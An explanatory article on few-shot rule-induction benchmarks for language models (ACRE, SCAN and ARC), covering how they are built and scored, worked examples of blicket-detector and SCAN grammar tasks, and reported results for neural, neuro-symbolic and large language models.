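# Few-shot abstraction benchmarks for language models: ACRE, SCAN and ARC

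## Learning a rule from a few examples, and how it is scored

ACRE, SCAN and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) are benchmarks that test whether an AI system can work out an unstated rule and apply it to new cases. In ACRE, short for Abstract Causal REasoning, the solver sees objects placed on a machine and has to work out which of them switch it on. In SCAN, it turns commands such as "jump around left after jump twice" into sequences of actions. Some of these commands combine known words in new ways. In ARC, it studies pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. Researchers built the three benchmarks between 2018 and 2021. In 2023, several groups tested large language models on them or on smaller versions of them.

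A task with lists of numbers has the same shape and fits in three lines. Suppose the solver first sees two lists, each with its output:

- [2, 5, 9] → [2]
- [1, 7, 4] → [1]

"Keep the smallest number" fits both pairs, and so does "keep the first number". A third pair decides between them:

- [6, 3, 8] → [6]

The smallest number is now 3, so only "keep the first number" still fits. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses these two candidate rules to illustrate rule induction, which means working out a general rule from particular examples.

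Strictly, the third pair does not determine the rule, because "Keep the first number, unless the list has ten entries" also fits all three pairs, and anyone can invent more such exceptions. A test of induction therefore relies on the solver and the designer finding the same rules natural. Qiu and colleagues note that how many examples a sound induction needs is an open research question. For their own list tasks, they checked the examples by hand and found that eight were generally enough.

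### The common format

Each task is a puzzle with one hidden function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *y*. The solver receives *k* solved pairs, called the seen examples, and then *n* more inputs, called the unseen examples, whose outputs the examiner withholds. A benchmark is a collection of such tasks.

What *f* looks like depends on the benchmark. In ACRE, *x* is a group of objects and there is a hidden set *B* of objects that work the machine; the machine lights up when *x* contains at least one member of *B*. In SCAN, *f* is a small grammar that gives each command its meaning. In ARC it is a change to a grid, such as moving a shape or swapping two colours. Qiu and colleagues used ACRE together with miniature versions of SCAN and ARC, in these sizes:

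| Benchmark | Input and output | Seen examples per task | Unseen examples per task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | objects; state of the machine | 6 | 4 | 100 |
| MiniSCAN | invented words; colour names | 14 | 10 | 100 |
| MiniARC | 5-by-5 grid; 5-by-5 grid | 3 | 3 | 130 |

The original SCAN does not fit this pattern well, because a network trains on thousands of commands before the test, so only the miniature version of SCAN is a few-shot task.

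### Examples in the prompt

A neural network ordinarily learns by changing its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Adapting a trained language model to a new task this way, called fine-tuning, typically takes thousands of labelled examples or more, so three examples are far too few. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied another method with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They put solved examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives, added an unsolved case at the end, and let the model continue the text without changing its weights.

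This is in-context learning. The setting is called "zero-shot" when the prompt contains no examples, "one-shot" when it contains one, and "few-shot" when it contains several. Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, because that was how many fitted into its context window, the amount of text it could take in at once. The limit was 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Larger models gained more from added examples than smaller ones did. It is less clear why the method works. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, lists attempts to explain it as Bayesian inference, a hidden form of gradient descent (the usual training procedure), linear regression, and learning to learn.

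The simplest way to give a language model a benchmark task is direct prompting, which means showing it the examples and asking for the next output without asking for a rule. *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (Yun, Sun and Pavlick, 2025) gives an example for ACRE. The model is told that some objects activate a light and others do not, and that the possible answers are "on", "off" and "unknown". It is then given three observations: a brown cube turns the light on, a yellow sphere leaves it off, and a brown cube together with a blue cylinder turns it on. The model must predict what the blue cylinder does alone. The correct answer is "unknown", because the cube would have turned the light on anyway.

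When Qiu and colleagues prompted the model directly, it answered each unseen example in a separate query, so an ACRE task took four queries and a MiniSCAN task ten. The model could therefore have applied different rules to examples from the same task.

### Induction, application and recall

To answer correctly under direct prompting, a solver has to find the rule and then carry it out on a new input, which is called rule application. A solver may manage only one of these steps. For example, one pupil may see that a column of figures needs adding up but get the sum wrong, while another may add correctly once told to add. An examiner can't tell from a wrong output alone which step failed.

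Researchers can separate finding a rule from applying it by asking the model to write its rule down and having an interpreter apply it to the unseen inputs. The interpreter may be a parser, a Python program or a language model. If *h* is the written rule and the interpreter *I* turns it into a working function, the predicted output for an input *x* is *y′* = *I*(*h*)(*x*). The interpreter doesn't see the examples, so the written rule must contain everything it needs to produce the outputs. If the interpreter makes no mistakes, the score measures induction. To measure application, researchers give the model a rule and ask only for outputs. Qiu and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-4 and found it much better at proposing rules than at following them.

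A model may also reach the right output without either skill, by recalling it. If the task and its solution were in the training text, the model could give the answer even with the seen examples deleted from the prompt. It is harder to judge a case where the model recalls only the rule. For example, a model trained on code has probably met "take the first element of a list" many times, so its induction consists of choosing a rule it already knows. People do much the same with familiar concepts. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model with examples in its prompt learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern from its training, and a score on unseen examples is not enough to distinguish the two.

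### New combinations of known parts

Many of the unseen cases, especially in SCAN, test compositional generalisation, which is the correct handling of new combinations of known parts. In *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization*, Li (2022) gives the example of a system that has learned from blue rectangles and green triangles and should also be able to handle a blue triangle. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, which introduced SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2018) give an example from language. They point out that a person who learns the invented verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice and then dax again", without being taught how "twice" applies to that verb.

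The reason for testing networks on this goes back to 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the mind is not, at the level of thought, a neural network of the kind then becoming popular. Their argument starts from systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think one thought can also think related ones. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) gives the example that anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A system that computes with symbols would explain this, because it stores the first sentence as a relation with three places, *I*(*a*, *b*, *c*), and whatever can build that expression has the parts to build *I*(*b*, *c*, *a*). A network can respond correctly to the first sentence without representing Ann, Bill and the introducing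 as separate parts, so its design doesn't guarantee that it can handle the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might serve as the hardware for a symbol system, but held that the explanation would then lie in the symbols. Researchers still dispute whether later networks have met the challenge.

The 1988 argument was about what a theory of the mind can explain, while a benchmark tests only whether a given network gets the new combinations right.

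### Raw accuracy and task accuracy

For a single task *τ* with *n* unseen examples, let *a*(*τ*) be the share of them that the solver answers correctly. Qiu and colleagues define two scores for a set of *T* tasks:

- raw accuracy = (1/*T*) × the sum of *a*(*τ*) over all tasks
- task accuracy = (1/*T*) × the number of tasks with *a*(*τ*) = 1

Raw accuracy is the percentage of unseen examples that a solver answers correctly, and task accuracy is the percentage of tasks in which it answers every unseen example correctly. If a solver gets three of four unseen examples right in each of five tasks, its raw accuracy is 75% and its task accuracy is zero.

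Under direct prompting, GPT-4 answered 61.7% of the unseen MiniSCAN examples correctly but completed none of the 100 tasks. On ACRE, its raw accuracy was 64.0% and its task accuracy was 28.0%. Earlier work had mostly reported raw accuracy. Qiu and colleagues prefer task accuracy as an estimate of induction, because a solver that has the rule should get all the cases in a task right. They take the gap between the two measures as a sign that the model reached some correct answers without the rule.

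If a solver had the same chance *p* of getting each unseen example right, independently of the others, it would complete a task with *n* unseen examples with probability *p* to the power *n*. For MiniSCAN, that is 0.617 to the tenth power, or about 0.8%, so GPT-4's score of zero is about what independent successes would produce. For ACRE, the same calculation gives about 17%. GPT-4 completed 28%, which means that its correct answers were clustered in certain tasks. It may have found the rule in those tasks, or they may have been easier.

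The calculation also shows why task accuracies from different benchmarks cannot be compared directly. A task with ten unseen examples gives a solver more chances to fail than a task with three. Task accuracy under direct prompting also still mixes the two skills, because a solver that has the right rule but misapplies it once, on the longest command, fails the whole task.

### Why the tasks are artificial, and why there are miniatures

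People mostly induce rules from untidy everyday situations, such as a neighbour's habits or a car's behaviour. The benchmarks are very different, which Qiu and colleagues list among the limits of their study. But artificial tasks have practical advantages. They are narrow enough for a few examples to point to one sensible rule. The designer knows the rule, so each question has a definite right answer, and for a grammar, a program can generate as many new examples as anyone wants. Invented material is also less likely to have appeared in a model's training text. This is a hypothesis, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, because outsiders cannot inspect the training text of models like GPT-4. It also becomes less plausible over time for any benchmark that anyone can download.

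The three benchmarks came out of different lines of research. SCAN took its commands from an earlier set of navigation tasks, and Lake and Baroni used it to test the neural networks of 2018 for systematicity, a subject of long-standing debate. The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. He designed ARC to compare people and machines that start from the same basic knowledge. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) modelled ACRE on experiments in developmental psychology in which young children watch a machine light up for certain objects, called "Blickets", and work out which objects those are.

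SCAN is too long for people to complete, so Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) introduced MiniSCAN in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*. It has only 14 study examples, so volunteers could learn it in one session and networks could be given the same test. They observed that claims about human generalisation had rested mostly on thought experiments in English, where people's knowledge of the language helps them. They therefore replaced the English words with pseudowords, invented words such as "dax" and "blicket", and shuffled their meanings for each participant.

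MiniARC uses 5-by-5 grids, whereas ARC grids can be as large as 30 by 30. Three solved pairs and one new input take 175 cells in MiniARC and up to 6,300 in ARC. Yun and colleagues found that three quarters of the ARC items they used took more than 2,000 tokens, nearly all of GPT-3's context window, and providers of commercial models charge by the token. Kim, Phunyaphibarn and colleagues (2022), in *Playgrounds for Abstraction and Reasoning*, had designed the small grids for a related reason, to spare builders of early systems from handling grids of every size. They warned that the format might constrain puzzle designers and that MiniARC alone would be a poor measure of general intelligence. Each ACRE problem has only ten pictures, so ACRE needed no smaller version.

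Language models without vision could not take pictures as input, so Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, replaced each ACRE picture with a written description or a list of numbers, and each ARC grid with rows of integers, with one integer per colour. Qiu and colleagues did the same with ACRE and MiniARC. The conversion changes the puzzle somewhat, because two cells that touch vertically in a grid end up a full row apart in the text. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) reports that GPT-4's ability to pick out an object depended heavily on how its cells were arranged in the text.

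## ACRE: which objects switch the machine on

ACRE is based on the "blicket detector", a machine that the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. It lights up and makes a noise when someone puts a Blicket on it, and a Blicket is simply any object that has this effect. An experimenter places objects on the machine, one at a time or together, and then asks a child which ones are Blickets and how to make the machine start or stop.

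Children did well when they had seen an object tested by itself. According to Zhang and colleagues, children also made accurate predictions about objects they had only indirect evidence for. Qiu and colleagues, summarising studies from 2001 and 2004, report that three- and four-year-olds could tell within two trials whether an object was a Blicket.

Two situations from those studies matter most for ACRE. In one, object A lights the machine alone, B does not, and the two light it together. B has been on a lit machine, but A explains the light. In the other, A and B light the machine together, and then A lights it alone. B has only been on a lit machine, but it may or may not be a Blicket, like the blue cylinder in the earlier example. A solver gets both wrong if it relies on covariation, meaning how often a possible cause and an effect occur together.

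### How Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark

Zhang and colleagues generated 30,000 tasks, which they call problems, as computer-rendered pictures of simple objects on a table. Each object is a metal or rubber cube, sphere or cylinder in one of eight colours, which makes 48 possible objects. Each task uses five to eight of them. The generator chooses their appearance at random, so colour and shape don't help identify the Blickets.

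Each task gives six example pictures of objects on a machine that is either lit or unlit. Three are an introduction and show a Blicket alone, a non-Blicket alone, and then both together. The other three show new objects in groups that may overlap, and one or two of these groups light the machine.

The solver then answers "on", "off" or "undetermined" to each of four unseen examples, called queries. Two queries show a single object. The other two, called interventions, add one or more objects to a picture the solver has already seen, in which the machine stayed off. The queries are only about what the machine would do and don't mention Blickets.

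The tasks form three sets of 10,000, and each set has its own training, validation and test portions. In the ordinary set, training and test tasks come from the same distribution. The other two test generalisation beyond it:

- **Compositionality split:** the test objects combine shape, material and colour in ways that never occur in training, although every single shape, material and colour does occur there.
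- **Systematicity split:** the machine lights up in three of the six seen pictures during training and in four during the test. The reasoning needed is the same.

### A worked task

Suppose the six seen examples are these:

- A → on
- B → off
- A and B → on
- C and D → on
- D → off
- C, E and F → on

The machine lights up whenever at least one Blicket is on it. With six objects there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of Blickets. A must be in the set and B must not, which leaves 16. Since C and D together lit the machine and D alone did not, C must be in and D must be out, which leaves four:

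- {A, C}
- {A, C, E}
- {A, C, F}
- {A, C, E, F}

C belongs to all four sets, so C alone would certainly turn the machine on, although nobody has tested it alone. E and F each belong to two of the four. The trial with C, E and F does not show whether E or F can turn the machine on, because C would have done so anyway. The correct answer for E is therefore "undetermined", as it is for E and F together.

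These objects illustrate the four types of query. The last column gives the answer of a solver that outputs "on" for any object that has appeared on a lit machine.

| Object | Type of query | Correct answer | Answer from co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | direct: the object lit the machine alone | on | on |
| C | indirect: its partner failed alone, so the object must be the cause | on | on |
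| D | screening-off: it was on a lit machine, but failed alone | off | on |
| E | backward-blocking: a known cause was always present with it | undetermined | on |

Using percentages would not fix this solver. D was on a lit machine in one of its two trials, so the solver might change its answer for D from "on" to "undetermined", which is also wrong. C and E were on a lit machine in every trial they appeared in, so the counts don't distinguish the object that must be a cause from the one that only might be.

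The interventions work the same way. When the starting picture shows D on an unlit machine, adding C gives "on", adding B gives "off", and adding E gives "undetermined".

"Undetermined" means that the evidence leaves both outcomes possible, however unequal their chances. If each object has a 1/2 chance of being a Blicket, the trial with C, E and F taken by itself raises the chance for E to 4/7. Learning that C is a Blicket brings it back to 1/2, and this backward correction gives the query type its name. If only one object in ten were a Blicket, E would probably not be one, and a sensible person might bet on "off", but that answer would be wrong under ACRE's scoring.

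### The 2021 results

Random guessing gives a raw accuracy of 33.3% and a task accuracy of about 1.2%. Always answering "on" gives 37.3% and 1.9%. Zhang and colleagues trained seven neural networks on the pictures, some designed for visual intelligence-test puzzles, and most did only slightly better than always answering "on". The best raw accuracy on the ordinary set was 43.6%, from CNN-BERT, and the best task accuracy was 3.6%.

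They also built three hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, systems. In each, a neural network first detects the objects and converts the pictures into a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each picture, a column for each object and a column for the machine. A separate procedure then looks for causes in the table:

- **NS-RW** uses the Rescorla–Wagner model, a psychological account of conditioning. It scores each object by its co-occurrence with a lit machine and answers a query from the highest-scoring object present.
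- **NS-PC** tests which columns are statistically independent once others are held fixed, and uses the answers to draw a diagram of causes.
- **NS-Opt** fits a function *g* for each column that predicts it from the others, and minimises the total prediction error.

NS-Opt also requires that no chain of causes lead back to its starting point. Let *W* be a matrix whose entries measure how strongly each column's function depends on each other column. The trace of *e*^(*W*∘*W*) − *I*, where *W*∘*W* squares each entry and *I* is the identity matrix, is zero only if there is no such chain, so NS-Opt constrains it to be zero. To answer a query, the system finds the value between 0 and 1 for the machine's state that best fits the learned functions, then applies thresholds to it.

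On the ordinary set, the scores in per cent were:

| System | Raw accuracy | Task accuracy | Direct | Indirect | Screening-off | Backward-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXGNet (neural) | 33.0 | 1.0 | 27.7 | 29.6 | 14.9 | 59.1 |
| CNN-BERT (neural) | 43.6 | 3.5 | 52.2 | 44.5 | 42.6 | 32.2 |
| NS-RW | 46.6 | 6.5 | 88.9 | 99.3 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| NS-PC | 59.3 | 21.2 | 84.5 | 29.3 | 78.3 | 20.5 |
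| NS-Opt | 66.3 | 27.0 | 91.6 | 69.3 | 85.4 | 12.0 |

As expected from the worked task, NS-RW gets nearly every indirect query right and almost every backward-blocking query wrong, which confirms that counting cannot solve half of the query types. It also has higher raw accuracy than any of the neural networks.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the neural networks also tended to rely on covariation. The clearest support comes from the systematicity split, where a simple image network, CNN-MLP, scored 87.6% on indirect queries, 11.6% on screening-off and 3.6% on backward-blocking. On the ordinary set, its scores were 56.3%, 44.9% and 9.7%, so the pattern was much weaker. New combinations of shape, material and colour hardly affected the networks' scores, but changing the number of lit pictures lowered them. It did not lower the scores of NS-PC or NS-Opt.

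MXGNet had the highest backward-blocking score in the table, 59.1%, but its overall score was no better than chance. A network that answered "undetermined" too often would get such scores without any causal reasoning.

NS-PC struggled because six trials are too few for reliable independence tests. NS-Opt handled everything except backward-blocking, probably because it produces only one fitted model of the machine. In those cases "undetermined" is correct because several models fit equally well.

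### A network that works with objects

A neural-network system called Aloe soon did much better. Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*, which they first posted before ACRE appeared and later extended to include ACRE. One network, trained without labels, divides each picture into objects and turns each object into a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, then compares all the objects across all the pictures. During training, the transformer also has to fill in objects that the researchers have hidden.

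Aloe's raw accuracy was 91.8% on the compositionality split and 93.9% on the systematicity split, compared with 69.0% and 67.4% for NS-Opt. On backward-blocking queries, it scored 78.8% and 94.5% respectively, compared with 13.5% and 16.1% for NS-Opt. It did worse than NS-Opt only on indirect queries in the systematicity split, scoring 71.2% against 88.4%. The researchers reused their settings from an object-tracking benchmark without tuning them for ACRE.

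Ding and colleagues took this as evidence against the view that neural networks can only find correlations. The result does show that the 2021 failures were not a limit of neural networks in general. But Aloe learned from thousands of ACRE tasks in which the machine always worked the same way, while a child in the original experiments had only a handful of trials. At test time, Aloe only had to work out which objects were Blickets. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that hidden biases in such datasets might let a system score well without the intended ability.

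Aloe still needed a separate stage to find the objects. In *Towards A Unified Neural Architecture for Visual Recognition and Reasoning*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2023) removed that stage and trained a single network on whole images. Object detection improved the network's reasoning more than the other recognition tasks they tried as preparation.

### ACRE as text

A system can fail on ACRE's pictures because it misreads them, and later experiments have separated seeing from reasoning. The text version replaces each object with a short phrase such as "red rubber sphere", and each picture with a list of these phrases followed by the state of the machine. Qiu and colleagues sampled 100 tasks from the original set and also tried a version that replaced every object with a number. Performance was similar.

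*REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically checked tasks for training language models, contains an ACRE task in this form. In the last three examples shown, five objects together turn the machine on, three of them leave it off, and the other two, a yellow metal sphere and a red metal cylinder, turn it on. At least one of the two must be a Blicket, but we can't tell which from these trials. The correct answer is therefore "undetermined" for either object alone and "on" for both together. Zhang and colleagues count a query about such a pair as indirect.

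Qiu and colleagues asked models to write a rule by labeling each object as a Blicket, not a Blicket, or undetermined. A short program then worked out the answers from the labels. Labels on single objects cannot express that at least one of two objects is a Blicket, but GPT-4 still completed 59% of the tasks using written rules, compared with 28% under direct prompting.

### Language models that choose their own trials

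ACRE fixes both the evidence and the kind of rule. More recent studies of language models mostly let the model choose what to put on the machine, and also require it to find out how the Blickets work together. The rule may be OR, as in ACRE, where any one Blicket lights the machine, or AND, where all of them must be present.

In an earlier study from 2022, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM could not work out causal structure from observations alone (cited in Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026, *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*). Some newer tests still give models only observations. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), which adapts tasks from developmental psychology for small language models, includes a blicket item on indirect evidence but none on AND and OR rules.

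*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the experiment into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them Blickets. At each step, the model put one object on the machine or took one off, and saw whether the light was on. After at most 32 steps, it received the full record and had to classify each object as a Blicket or not.

The researchers measured how much information the model gained from each step. If *N* hypotheses fit the evidence before a trial and *M* fit afterwards, and all are equally likely, the trial yields log₂(*N*/*M*) bits. Suppose a solver knows that two of four objects are Blickets. Six possible pairs and two possible rules give 12 hypotheses. The solver puts one object on the machine. If the light comes on, three hypotheses survive and the solver gains 2 bits. If the machine stays dark, nine survive and the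 solver gains only 0.4 bits. Under an AND rule, the machine stays dark whenever a single object is tested.

AND rules are still no harder than OR rules in principle. On an AND machine, a solver can start with every object in place and take them off one at a time, since only removing a Blicket turns the light off. This mirrors adding single objects to an empty OR machine. A program that always chose the most informative step solved both kinds of game perfectly, in a similar number of steps.

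The language models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse on AND rules than on OR rules. Some, including DeepSeek's reasoning model, at times explored less efficiently than a program that moved objects at random. To test whether poor exploration alone explained the errors, GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the record of the ideal program's trials. Every model then improved on AND rules, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score. The others still drew wrong conclusions from evidence that was enough to determine the answer.

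Human adults have a similar preference for OR. In earlier experiments with ambiguous evidence, four-year-olds accepted an AND rule when previous trials had pointed to one, while adults tended to stay with OR. Most of the language models answered like the adults. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models learn this preference from text written by adults, though they did not test this. The gap between AND and OR disappeared when they had the model list enough different hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose steps that would eliminate as many as possible.

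Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave people and six models a comparable game. Two of the four objects worked the machine, and the solver could test any combination and stop at any time. To succeed, the solver had to name exactly the right objects and choose the right rule.

| Solver | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
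| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 succeeded more often than the adults under both rules, and stronger models have appeared since. The 24 trials per rule were six arrangements run four times each, so they provide less evidence than 24 different arrangements would. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally fell short of the "top" human participants on AND rules, but they defined that group as people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten it.

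Another 102 adults watched a paired participant's trials instead of choosing their own. Under the AND rule, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the people who had chosen the trials, although both groups saw the same evidence. A third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% of them succeeded. Like the watchers, ACRE's solvers cannot choose the trials, though they face the easier OR rule.

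One reason for poor exploration may be confirmation bias, a preference for tests that agree with one's current guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) examined this in 192 blicket games with four or eight objects and two or three Blickets. Besides AND and OR, the games included XOR, or "exclusive or", which for two Blickets means that exactly one must be on the machine. The models alternated between guessing and testing, and the lenient scoring counted a correct guess at any point as a success. Success rates ranged from 11% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model answering without extended reasoning, to 80% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

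Models that more often tested combinations they expected to leave the machine off tended to succeed more often. Jhaveri and colleagues then told the models to make each new test the opposite of the last in some respect. Success rates rose for all five models that reasoned at length before answering. Qwen3-32B gained the most, rising from 57% to 86%, while two others gained only two percentage points. With extended reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 64% to 56% under the same instruction.

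Alderete and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Amigo AI, made the game harder by changing the rule partway through. Over 1,085 trials they compared a plain agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two assisted versions. One followed a fixed plan of testing single objects, testing combinations, reviewing the hypotheses and verifying. The other had the same plan plus a set of monitors, run by a smaller model, that checked for signs that the current hypotheses no longer held and added stages to the plan. The plan accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy, while the monitors helped the agent detect that the rule had changed.

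The researchers had supplied that possibility in advance by writing a monitor that checked whether a rule had worked for several trials and then stopped. They had also written monitors for machines that respond to the order of the objects or work only some of the time, but on those machines the assisted agents did not reliably do better than the plain one.

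## SCAN: known words in new combinations

In SCAN, the hidden rule is a small grammar instead of a set of objects. The benchmark is named after the CommAI Navigation tasks, which Lake and Baroni simplified to create it. The commands use 13 words, and the outputs use six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right).

### The grammar

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, wrote the grammar out in five lines. In words, it works like this:

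- "Walk", "look", "run" and "jump" each produce the action of the same name.
- "Left" or "right" puts a turn before the action, so "jump left" gives LTURN JUMP. "Turn left" gives LTURN alone.
- "Opposite" doubles the turn, so "jump opposite left" gives LTURN LTURN JUMP.
- "Around" repeats the turn and the action four times, so "jump around left" gives LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.
- "Twice" and "thrice" repeat everything that the phrase before them produces.
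- "And" joins two phrases in the order in which they stand. "After" also joins two phrases, but the second one comes first in the output.

The command "jump opposite left and walk thrice" takes four steps to translate:

1. "And" splits the command into "jump opposite left" and "walk thrice".
2. "Jump opposite left" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP.
3. "Walk thrice" becomes WALK WALK WALK.
4. "And" keeps the order, which gives LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

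If "after" replaced "and", the three WALKs would come first. "Thrice" applies only to "walk" because the grammar attaches it to a phrase before joining that phrase to another.

SCAN's rules generate 20,910 commands. Four verbs can stand alone. These verbs and "turn" can each take either direction, alone or with "opposite" or "around", which makes 30 more phrases. Each of these 34 phrases can stand as it is or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102. A command is either one of these 102 phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so the total is 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910. Lake and Baroni give the same total, but later papers sometimes differ. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021), for example, gives around 27,000.

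### What each split withholds

SCAN uses the same grammar in every split, so its difficulty depends almost entirely on which commands are used for training and which for testing.

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. One network turned the command into a list of numbers, and a second produced the actions from that list. An answer counted as correct only if the whole action sequence matched. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) later tested the best of these networks on new splits. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) added a split based on a general measure of novelty. The table gives the best recurrent-network score from each paper.

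| Split | Missing from training | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random fifth of the commands | 99.8% | Lake and Baroni |
| Length | all commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% | Lake and Baroni |
| Added primitive, "turn left" | "turn left" in any longer command | 90.3% | Lake and Baroni |
| Added primitive, "jump" | "jump" in any longer command | 1.2% | Lake and Baroni |
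| "Jump around right" | commands with this phrase | 98.4% | Loula and colleagues |
| "Around right" | "around right" with any verb | 2.5% | Loula and colleagues |
| Maximum compound divergence | as many combinations of rules as possible | 6.1% | Keysers and colleagues |

In the random split, a test command is new as a whole, but its parts occur many times in training. Networks trained on only 4% of the commands reached about 93% accuracy, while those trained on 1%, or about 210 commands, reached 5%.

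In the length split, networks train on 16,990 commands and are tested on the 3,920 that need 24 to 48 actions. The best network was 20.8% accurate, partly because it ended its action sequences at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced it to produce the correct number of actions, its accuracy rose to 60.2%.

The "jump" split is closest to the example of the invented verb "to dax". The network is trained on "jump" alone, along with every kind of command for "walk", "run" and "look", and must then carry out commands such as "jump twice". It does better with "turn left" because LTURN appears in the output of many other training commands, such as "walk left", which teach it how that action behaves in a sequence, while JUMP appears in the output of only one. The network's internal representation of "jump" also ended up far from those of the other verbs, so nothing it had learned about them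 carried over.

Loula and colleagues removed this difficulty by testing an unseen combination of familiar words instead of a new verb. In the "around right" split, the training data includes "jump around left" and "jump right" but never a verb followed by "around right". The network failed almost completely on commands with that phrase. When training left out only "jump around right" and included the phrase with the other three verbs, the network scored nearly perfectly. It could transfer the whole phrase from one verb to another without being able to build it from "around" and "right".

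The errors were also unlike those of someone who had learned the rules. One network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong. Another handled "jump right after walk around right" but made one of the four turns in "walk around right" in the wrong direction. A learner that had found the rule should have improved all at once, but the accuracy of Lake and Baroni's network rose gradually as they added longer "jump" commands to its training, reaching 38.3% with 8 commands and 88.4% with 32. These figures depend partly on the training method, though. Bastings and colleagues got about 88% from 8 commands with a better-tuned procedure.

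### Maximum compound divergence

The hand-made splits do not rank models consistently. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee et al., 2020) collected results for many systems. A recurrent network scored 2.5% on the "around right" split and 47.6% on the equivalent split for "opposite right", while a transformer scored 53.3% and 3.0%, so a researcher could make either design look better by choosing the split.

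Keysers and colleagues used a calculation to split the data into training and test sets, instead of choosing a phrase to hold out. They call the individual rules of the grammar "atoms" and the combinations of rules used to build a command "compounds". A good test of compositional generalisation should have the same atoms as the training set, in similar proportions, but very different compounds. For example, a system could train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Who produced Inception?".

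Let *p* be the share of a compound in the training set and *q* its share in the test set. The compound divergence is

*D* = 1 − the sum of *p*^0.1 × *q*^0.9 over all compounds.

The compound divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no compound in common. The atom divergence has the same form with both exponents set to 0.5. The small exponent on *p* means that the presence of a compound in training matters much more than its frequency. Suppose there are only two compounds, and one makes up 90% of the test set. If that compound makes up 10% of the training set, the divergence is 0.15. At 1%, the divergence is 0.30, but if the compound is missing from training, the divergence is 0.87.

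In practice, the shares are weighted so that a small combination that nearly always occurs inside a larger one does not count twice. A program then builds the split one command at a time, always adding the command that best keeps the atom divergence below 0.02 and the compound divergence as high as possible. For SCAN, this gives a compound divergence of about 0.74, compared with 0.05 for a random split and 0.44 for a split by output length.

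All three designs that Keysers and colleagues tested scored close to 100% on a random split. On the maximum compound divergence splits, a recurrent network scored 6.1% and two kinds of transformer scored about 1%. On SCAN, accuracy stayed near 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2 and then fell as the divergence grew.

### Simple models and the reversed task

Bastings and colleagues argued that even a high score on SCAN can be misleading. Each phrase in a command produces its own sequence of actions, and these sequences hardly depend on one another. A network can therefore translate a command phrase by phrase without taking account of what it has already written, though it must count a little for "thrice" and change the order once for "after".

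To test this, they cut the connections that fed the network its previous action. Without them, the networks still scored 100% on the random split and 91–92% on "turn left", where they did better than the intact networks. A strong memory for past outputs may even hurt performance on SCAN, because the network can learn accidental patterns in the training sequences.

NACS reverses the SCAN task. The solver sees the actions and has to produce a command that would cause them. Several answers may be right. WALK JUMP could come from "walk and jump" or "jump after walk", and four left turns could come from "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice". The scoring program therefore translates the answer back into actions and checks that they match the original ones.

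The reversal makes the correct continuation depend on earlier output. A solver that has written "walk" must continue with "and", while one that has written "jump" must continue with "after". The damaged networks fell to 51–61% on the random split and to 17–19% on "turn left". Intact networks with attention, a mechanism for accessing individual input items, stayed at 99.8% on the random split.

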